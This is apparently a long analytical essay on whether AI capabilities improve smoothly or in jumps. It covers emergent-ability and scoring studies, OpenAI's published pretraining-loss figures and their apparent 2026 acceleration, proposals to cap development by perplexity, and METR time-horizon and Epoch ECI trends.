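As accuracy per token, p, rises from 0.80 to 0.98, the score for complete answers, p¹⁰, rises from about 0.11 to 0.82. The same models improve in a straight line when scored by how many tokens they get wrong. The slope of p¹⁰ is 10p⁹, so one percentage point of extra accuracy per token adds about 0.02 percentage points to the complete-answer score at p = 0.50, but more than 8 at p = 0.98. Small test sets exaggerate the effect. At p = 0.50, a model gets about one answer in a thousand completely right, so it will usually score zero on a test of a hundred questions.

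Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, and the improvement was smooth. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

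They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the reported cases. More than 92 per cent of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the target exactly. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gives a point only if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option. For LaMDA, the jumps under the multiple-choice rule disappeared when the team switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

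In their last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced sudden jumps in small image models, which had not shown them before. One method was to give credit only when a model classified every image in a set correctly. The experiment shows that a scoring rule is enough to produce the pattern, but not that a scoring rule lies behind every case. They wrote that "nothing in this paper should be interpreted as claiming" that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not independent.

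The strict score is the right one for tasks that need a completely correct answer. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person, and a program with one wrong character may not run, so partial credit would be misleading. Schaeffer and colleagues explained why the curve is steep, but people who need the whole answer to be correct still see a sudden improvement.

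### Thresholds that survive a gentler score

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022. They found that on six of the BIG-Bench tasks, loss on the correct answers improved in small models while accuracy stayed near chance. But they thought partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because some of their cases were classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

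Multiple-choice tests can hide progress in a different way. According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), scores on these tests are hard to forecast because a forecaster has to predict how much probability a model gives to each wrong option, as well as to the right one. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, it gets the point when the other three options each have less than 0.3, but loses it when one of them has 0.4.

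In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) measured models' progress by loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on one mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size and however much text they had seen. On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, a set of mathematical word problems and its Chinese translation), models scored at chance level until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11 per cent.

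The threshold remained on the two exams when Du and colleagues used continuous scores. The probability of the correct option stayed flat and then began to rise at the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, which they reasonably attributed to the models becoming less confident in their wrong guesses rather than better at the questions. Without any information about the answer to a question with four options, the best strategy is to give each option a probability of 0.25. This produces a Brier score of 0.75, and the models did no better than that before the threshold.

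This result fits together with the scaling laws in a simple way. If loss falls with model size as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, it reaches a threshold η when

N = N₀·(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

and a model smaller than this scores at chance however smoothly its loss has been falling. Someone who knew η could say in advance how large a model would have to be. But the scores of models above the threshold loss are all flat, so they give no clue to where η is.

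Du and colleagues found that once loss fell below 2.2, scores began to climb gradually rather than jumping. The 2.2 figure applies only to their text and their way of dividing it into tokens, and they cautioned that losses on different collections of text are not comparable. Their experiment is strong evidence that a threshold can remain even when the score is continuous, but weaker evidence for a jump that would make one model very different from the one just before it.

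### Chance, and what changes inside the model

Most scaling graphs show one training run for each model size. Every run starts from random parameters, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied how much the seed affects the results. They trained small models hundreds of times on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs largely succeeding and others failing. As size increased, the share of successful runs and the average score generally rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

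A graph with one run per size can therefore show a jump when only the odds of learning the method have changed, and a different seed may give a smooth line. To check whether strict scoring had created the two clusters, Zhao and colleagues rescored each answer by its loss on the worst token, a continuous measure. The clusters were still there, so the models really did divide into those that had learned the method and those that hadn't.

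There was also a sharp boundary at a much smaller size. No model with fewer than three layers succeeded, but some with three did. The experiment therefore partly supports both sides of the dispute, since models below a minimum size could not learn the skill, and above that size the chance of learning it rose slowly.

Zhao and colleagues tested real language models by taking two small Qwen2.5 models, randomising part of each and continuing to train them on news text mixed with MMLU questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the text, the runs of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored at least about 25 per cent in every run. The two groups differed largely in whether the model had learned to reply with one of the permitted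 letters. This difference in behaviour is real but modest, and nobody has retrained a frontier model 80 times to see whether its most valuable abilities follow the same pattern.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the change within individual training runs. They used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, and studied ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers. The probability of the correct next token stayed very small for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. After the earliest stage, copies were saved every 1,000 steps in a run of 143,000. The timing of the jump varied between seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. Larger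 models learned it earlier on average, and all ten seeds learned it at each of the two largest sizes.

The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on when it predicts the next one. Some heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to concentrate on the relevant earlier numbers. To test whether this caused the jump, the team imposed the attention patterns from the copy after the jump on the copy before it. Doing this for enough heads gave the earlier copy most of the missing performance. This is hard to explain as an artifact of scoring, because the intervention changed what the model could do while the scoring method stayed the same. The tasks were very simple, though, and each measurement used a single prompt. The jump comes at slightly different times for different prompts, so an average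 over several would look less abrupt.

Averaging may also explain how total loss can fall so smoothly if models learn many things abruptly. If a model acquired a thousand small skills at a thousand different times, and each one instantly cut its average loss by 0.001, the loss curve would fall by 1 in steps too small to see. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such steps in a model learning to add three-digit numbers. They first grouped the examples whose losses fell at the same times, and the groups corresponded to the positions of the digits. They then separated the effects of moving the parameters in different directions, which also revealed when the model learned to carry a digit, something the ordinary loss curves had not shown.

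*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast between smooth loss and changing output. In five training runs of a small model, the average length of the correctly spelled words it produced rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters during the same part of training in which several other measures shifted. Learning to spell is much simpler than doing a job, but these measures were continuous.

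### The dispute in late 2026

Researchers now mostly disagree about how common sharp changes are and how well anyone can predict them. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, make the best recent case for predictability. The team, at Apple, carried out 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested 12 common benchmarks. They found that a formula much like OpenAI's for HumanEval described accuracy well:

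−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. They fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to forecast accuracy in runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about two percentage points, and the largest, on mathematical word problems, was under six. But they fitted it only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The data therefore exclude the range where an ability first appears, as with OpenAI's hardest programming problems.

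Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reached a much less encouraging result when they reviewed 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Of the other 28, some got worse with scale, some rose and fell, and some were too noisy to show a trend. Only the group labelled "breakthrough" had the sudden rise that the emergence dispute is about. Results also depended on the set-up. Performance on a test of common sense rose and fell in one team's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's, which used different models and a different question format. The review is better evidence that forecasts for single tasks are unreliable than that capability increases suddenly.

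In their 2026 summary of the field, Lourie, Cho and colleagues said that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. They added, in a point both sides can accept, that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even when nobody could have predicted them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, also treats smooth average loss and abrupt individual abilities as compatible. It adds that a change in behaviour and a change inside the model need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) says it is still debated whether abilities really appear suddenly, and notes that capability keeps improving on either view.

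The original "mirage" explanation therefore still explains many cases, including some of the most famous, but not all of them. The best evidence for real abrupt change comes from small models and simple tasks, where researchers can train with many random seeds and intervene on the model's internal parts. Almost all of this work is on pretraining. Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning afterwards, and researchers can learn little from a smooth pretraining loss about how evenly that skill develops.

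### What this means for the claim that capability won't jump

OpenAI's forecast supports Altman's picture of continuous progress in loss, but gives much less support to the idea of continuous progress in the ability to do a particular piece of work. If an office task takes 100 steps and any uncorrected mistake spoils the result, an AI system that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time finishes about 13 per cent of such tasks. At 99.9 per cent, it finishes about 90 per cent. An employer could reasonably regard the first system as useless and hand the whole task to the second, even though the second is less than two percentage points more reliable per step. Altman's complaint in 2024 that GPT-4 could only occasionally complete a ten-step task fits this pattern, since a system with 80 per cent reliability per step would succeed about one time in nine.

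The calculation understates the success rate of a system that can notice and fix its own mistakes. The curve is also continuous, though steep. If reliability took three years to rise from 98 to 99.9 per cent, the success rate would take the same three years to rise from 13 to 90 per cent, and people who tested the system every month would see it rising. The change would be abrupt for them only if the developer released nothing during that time, or if the task had no value until the success rate passed some level.

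AGI, in the sense of matching people across most intellectual work, involves a very large number of tasks. If their thresholds lie at different points, a broad measure of capability can rise smoothly while individual tasks go from impossible to routine, just as many small steps can add up to a smooth loss curve. General capability would jump only if many important thresholds lay close together. Du and colleagues found four sets of questions with the same threshold, but two were exams and the other two were the same mathematical problems in different languages, so this is only weak evidence that thresholds cluster across intellectual work as a whole.

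## The laboratories' own training records

Scaling experiments relate loss to compute, but they don't show how loss has fallen from year to year, because a laboratory can add compute steadily, in bursts or not at all. Until late 2026, outsiders could mostly only guess. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's internal figures going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

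### What OpenAI measured

The figures are log-perplexities, another name for loss. OpenAI tested each model after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. Aubard (2026) reports in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that Pachocki put an unnamed model with notable results in mathematics at about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct next token.

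Pachocki thinks such small differences matter because he sees a language model as a compressor. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a file can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make shorter files. A million tokens of OpenAI's code would take up roughly 179 kilobytes with GPT-3.5 as the compressor, 164 with GPT-4 and 137 with the model at 0.76. Some of the reduction is easy and comes from tokens such as indentation and closing brackets. To shrink the file further, a model has to predict tokens that depend on what the program is for. In Pachocki's view, most other techniques in modern AI are "harnessing" the intelligence that training on next-token prediction produces.

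He also proposed perplexity for the practical reason that tests of particular skills stop being useful as models master them, whereas perplexity has stayed "informative" (quoted in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*). He associated GPT-4's level with the first productive chain-of-thought reasoning, and losses below 0.8 with the "emergence of transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics".

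Pachocki matched these abilities to loss levels after the fact, using one company's models. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the chart. Pachocki did not claim otherwise, and when he extended the trend to between 0.68 and 0.70, Aubard notes, he said he did not know what a model at that level could do. Du and colleagues' experiments suggest why such predictions are hard, since a threshold could not be located from models that had not yet reached it.

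Nobody knows the lowest loss possible on this code either, so it is hard to judge how much progress a given drop represents. Suppose that the part of the loss above the minimum shrinks with compute to the power −0.15, the exponent from the earlier example, and that a developer changes nothing but scale. The same drop on the chart, from 0.91 to 0.76, would take about 7 times as much compute if the minimum is 0.3 and about 82 times as much if it is 0.6.

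### The break in February 2026

Two days after OpenAI's post, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of the figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the 13 models OpenAI had reported by release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break:

L(t) = L₀ − 0.022(t − t₀) before the break

L(t) = L₀ − 0.156(t − t₀) after it

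Here t is the date in years, t₀ is the date of the break and L₀ is the loss at that point. The best fit puts the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times faster. The fit excludes a newer, unreleased OpenAI model.

This is a change in speed, with no jump in the fitted loss. Two lines with different slopes meet at a corner whose date doesn't depend on how the axes are drawn, unlike the apparent bend in an exponential curve. But this kind of fit produces a corner even if the speed changed gradually over several months, so February 2026 is the date that best divides the data, not necessarily the date of any event at OpenAI.

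The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph came from the way OpenAI measured loss, thezvi reports. Thezvi doubted this but noted that OpenAI had admitted the held-out sample was small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with GPT-4o in 2024, and its figures may not correct for the change. If a new tokenizer divides the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code as a whole equally well will have a loss per token of 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change of that size would hide more than two years of progress at the slow rate. It could make progress after GPT-4 look slower than it was, but it would not explain why loss fell faster in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

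Changes in training data could matter more. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if it has improved at nothing else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. They decided that loss on a fixed dataset could not fairly rank models trained on different data, so they compared the models on ten easy benchmarks instead. Better data improved their small models as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have, and better model design as much as a 3.7-fold increase. They expected data quality to matter less in large models.

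Measuring loss on code alone probably did not create a sevenfold change. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. He used code, web pages and a miscellaneous mixture, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed when he switched between them. OpenAI's models may differ from these.

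If the break is real, OpenAI may have been catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI could then apply those improvements in a few larger runs, using computing power it already had. Outside estimates suggest that the largest runs take three to four months, which would fit within the five or six months that gw estimates between Spud and the later model. gw criticises Cotra and Denain for leaving out this explanation, but does not claim to have proved it.

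The overall averages fit this account fairly well. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the publication of the figures in November 2026, the best loss that Pachocki discussed fell from about 0.91 to 0.76. This is about 0.04 a year, nearly twice the slow rate and about a quarter of the fast one. If researchers made steady progress but OpenAI did not use much of it in a large pretraining run until 2026, the loss of its released models would stay flat for a long time and then fall steeply.

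Another possibility is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research. Evidence from inside the laboratories is hard to inspect. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Loss in 2027 may help distinguish the two explanations, since it should fall more slowly once a backlog runs out but keep falling quickly if AI is speeding up research. The backlog explanation is stronger for now because it accounts for both the flat years and the steep months, but nine months of data cannot rule out a contribution from AI.

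Compute figures would help to separate the explanations. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models simply used much more compute, they might lie on the same curve as GPT-4. If they fell well below it, OpenAI would have found better methods or data. The dates on which training ended would show whether the models were finished as close together as they were released.

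### Whether GPT-4 was a step

Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At the slow rate of 0.022 a year, that drop would take about three and a half years. GPT-4 was released less than four months after ChatGPT introduced the public to GPT-3.5.

The comparison probably makes GPT-4's step look too small, because the slow rate was calculated from data that include that step. From GPT-3.5 to February 2026, a fall of 0.022 a year adds up to between 0.07 and 0.09, depending on the date used for GPT-3.5. The drop to GPT-4 alone is about that large. OpenAI's loss then hardly changed for a long time. Thezvi saw little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, was an exception, with a loss of about 0.876. Even at the average rate of improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, a drop of 0.08 would take between four and five years.

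How abrupt the step was depends on which dates are used. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a GPT-3.5 result dated March 2022, a year before GPT-4's release. According to Altman, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. It is less certain when GPT-3.5's training ended, but it must have been before that model's release. The last row of the table assumes that training ended one or two months before March 2022.

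| Start and end of the interval | Length | Fall in loss, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release to GPT-4's release | About 3½ months | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4's release | 12 months | 0.08 |
| End of GPT-3.5's training to end of GPT-4's training | 4 to 7 months | 0.14 to 0.24 |

The rate in every row is well above 0.022. Dating the models by when they were trained makes the step in the ChatGPT winter somewhat less dramatic, but the step still does not fit a steady trend. The rate in the last row is about as fast as the decline in 2026, or faster.

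The choice of dates can also distort the later part of the curve. Raschka says OpenAI's chart uses release or evaluation dates, so it does not show when each training run ended. If two models finish training a year apart, and the developer waits seven months to release the first but only two to release the second, the releases are seven months apart and progress looks 1.7 times as fast as it was. Shorter waits could account for some of the acceleration in 2026, but hardly for a factor of seven.

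This is consistent with the finding that GPT-4's final loss fell almost exactly where OpenAI had predicted from much smaller runs. The improvement came suddenly because OpenAI moved a long way along the scaling curve in one model. If it had trained and released five models of intermediate size, the public would have seen the same improvement in six smaller steps. OpenAI's record also begins with GPT-3.5, so it has no earlier trend to show whether the drop to GPT-4 was unusual.

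The record is mixed evidence for Altman's claim that capability climbs without jumps. The curve dropped, stayed nearly level for almost three years and then dropped again, which does not fit a continual exponential well. But capability did not stay level during those years.

### What loss leaves out

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Each company measures loss on its own code. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) explains that readers can therefore compare the slopes of the two curves but not the values. A loss of 0.80 at one company might correspond to 0.70 or 0.90 at the other.

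Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Oaoage lists four OpenAI models for which this matters, with their scores on AECI, a capability index where higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
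| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but the reasoning models o1 and o3 both score higher. GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss, yet their scores differ by 22 points. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes this difference largely to reinforcement learning. The pattern is similar but smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

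Ivanov estimated how much improvement loss fails to capture. For his 19 open-weight models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted the equation

ECI = a + b·(loss) + c·(release date)

ECI, the Epoch Capabilities Index, is a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. The coefficient c, the yearly improvement among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points. The best open-weight models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of that pace remained with loss held fixed (margin of error 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and the equation fitted the scores well. He was unsure whether the result would hold for the leading closed models.

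Loss and capability can also start improving faster at different times. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four capability measures when reasoning models arrived in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. A historian dating the turning point could reasonably choose 2024 from those measures or 2026 from the loss curve. Outsiders who relied on OpenAI's releases could not have identified the 2026 break at the time, because the company published the figures about nine months later. The delay supports the idea that people may not recognise an important change when it happens, even if those running the training can see it in their data.

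### A limit drawn by agreement

Pachocki wanted to use loss to control the pace of development as well as to describe it. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Abu-Fadel points out that he specified neither the limits nor the milestone. Aubard found no signed agreement or threshold that the industry had adopted.

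Suppose developers set the limit at 0.70. Users could hardly tell a model at 0.701 from one at 0.699, but only the second would break the agreement. Like the council's weight limit for heaps of sand, the agreement would set an exact boundary where there is no natural one. It would also create an identifiable moment, when the first model crossed the limit. OpenAI could foresee that moment, because it can forecast a large run's final loss from smaller runs and measure the loss during training. A laboratory would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the 2026 rate, compared with almost three years at the older rate.

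A common limit on perplexity would require testing all the leading companies' models on the same dataset. Pachocki did not say who would judge compliance, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside organisation could fairly easily assemble such a dataset. They worry more about companies gaming the measure. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. Since −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero, the model's average loss would be infinite, and it would satisfy any upper limit on ability, however capable it was. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company might find subtler ones, or change its tokenizer or training objective in ways that make it unclear whether it has cheated.

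A more basic problem is that loss misses some gains. If Ivanov's estimate applies to the leading laboratories, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan objects that a cap would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He prefers to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

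Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, because even an incomplete one would give people more time, but they want it to restrict improvements in training methods as well. Otherwise companies could keep developing better methods without using them in a large run. A company could then apply several years of improvements at once if the agreement lapsed or the company broke it. The limit would have kept loss level for a time and then made a sudden fall more likely, much as gw believes two years of unused research did at OpenAI in 2026.

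## Benchmark trends from GPT-4 to late 2026, and what their scales can show

Loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds after pretraining, so measuring progress since GPT-4 also requires testing finished models. Ordinary benchmarks work poorly over several years, because GPT-4 would have scored near zero on a test hard enough for the models of 2026. METR and Epoch AI have each built a scale that covers both generations. METR's time horizon measures capability in hours of human work, while Epoch AI's ECI combines many benchmarks. The two scales mainly help show whether capability has risen without jumps.

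### How METR computes a time horizon

METR hires skilled professionals and times them on self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the usual number of human attempts at about four per task. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had too few valid attempts and used an expert's figure instead. AI models then try the same tasks, normally six times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

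METR next fits a curve to each model's results:

P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

P is the probability that the model completes a task of length t. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Because σ(0) is one half, the model has an even chance of completing a task of length h, which is its time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β were 0.7, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks.

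GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes, roughly the time it takes to look up a fact online. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, has a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works unattended. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

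A model with an even chance of success overall can also succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How Epoch AI joins many benchmarks into one scale

The ECI uses the same logistic function without any human timings. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

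score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α, the slope, is higher when a benchmark separates models within a narrow range of capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The team found the values of C, D and α that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

The method can compare models that never took the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50 per cent on the easy one. A newer model scores 98 per cent on the easy one and 50 per cent on the hard one. Since σ(3.9) is about 0.98, the newer model is 3.9 units above the old model, and the hard benchmark is 3.9 units harder than the easy one. A third model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 88 per cent, which puts it 2 units above the newer model. It is therefore 5.9 units above the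 old model, although the two have no benchmark in common.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so researchers have to choose both. In the original version, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI later rescaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. The same rescaling would put GPT-4 at about 125, though Epoch AI has since refitted the index to newer data. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives late-2026 scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking depends on the subject. Astra scores 170 when only mathematics benchmarks are used, but with only software engineering benchmarks it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 leads with 167.

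Ho and colleagues also worked out how to translate the ECI into time horizons. In their original units, and with the horizon in minutes,

h = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-4 this gives 3.8 minutes, very close to METR's figure. For GPT-5 it gives about three hours, which is somewhat too long. Across the models that both organisations had tested, the ECI accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Because C is in the exponent, each fixed increase in capability multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. The horizon doubles with about every 4.5 points on the current ECI scale. The same models, in the same order, can therefore follow a straight line on a graph of the ECI and show exponential growth on a graph of time horizons.

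### From four minutes to 27 hours

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to 27 hours is a factor of 405, or 8.7 doublings. It took 44 months, so the horizon doubled about every 5.1 months on average. If it had doubled every 3.6 months since GPT-4's release, it would have reached about 330 hours.

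METR measured the two ends of this comparison on different sets of tasks. In January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By May even the larger suite was too easy for the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

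The human timings are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for failed attempts, small samples and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If that error applied equally to every task, the number of doublings would not change. If it applied only to the long ones, there would have been between 7.5 and 9.9 doublings since GPT-4, and the average doubling time would be between 4.5 and 5.9 months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that might alter the doubling time.

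The doublings may also represent unequal amounts of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian estimate from the data how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on the time it takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic axis as METR does. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps are tenfold. Their curves predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's on all 12 of their measures, with much of the gain coming from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which include GPT-4. Of the 8.7 doublings since GPT-4's release, 2.9 lie between 4 and 30 minutes, where a doubling takes the least improvement.

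Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted their estimate of each model's ability without converting it into human time, the result was almost identical to METR's graph after rescaling. But they warn that tasks longer than those now available could contain another flat stretch or a steep one.

A true exponential has a constant doubling time, but the horizon's has kept getting shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives the first three figures in this table.

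| Period | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | About 210 days |
| 2024 | About 185 days |
| January to August 2025 | About 135 days |
| METR's report of November 2026 | About 110 days |

Altman's "continual exponential" understates this record, since the pace has nearly doubled. But the table shows that the pace changed gradually, which is consistent with his view that there was no single moment. Greenblatt had thought that much larger reinforcement learning and pretraining runs might produce a leap in 2025, to a horizon of eight hours by August. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but he saw no very large jumps.

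The trend has predicted near-term progress reasonably well. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called her forecasts much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her January forecast, but the tasks had changed, so the comparison is loose.

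The ECI also stayed near its earlier trend. Ho and colleagues had estimated that the leading models gained 0.55 units a year on the original scale, or about 13 points on the current one. At that pace, scores would rise from GPT-5's 150 to 166 in about 15 months, by early November 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 at about that time or a little earlier. So neither capability measure shows an acceleration similar in size to the sevenfold one in OpenAI's pretraining loss from February 2026.

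### What the METR graph leaves out

METR's staff have often complained about how people use their graph. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph". People often misread an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do anyone's job for a day. METR's testers start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelance contractor, so an employee who knows the code would be faster. The tasks are also cleaner than most work. They come with full instructions, they don't involve other people, and a program can check the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

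Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also argues that the tasks are unrealistic, and adds that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. The sampling problem affects the length assigned to each task more than the ranking of the models. The lack of realism matters more for AGI, because AGI concerns most intellectual work, not only the parts a program can grade.

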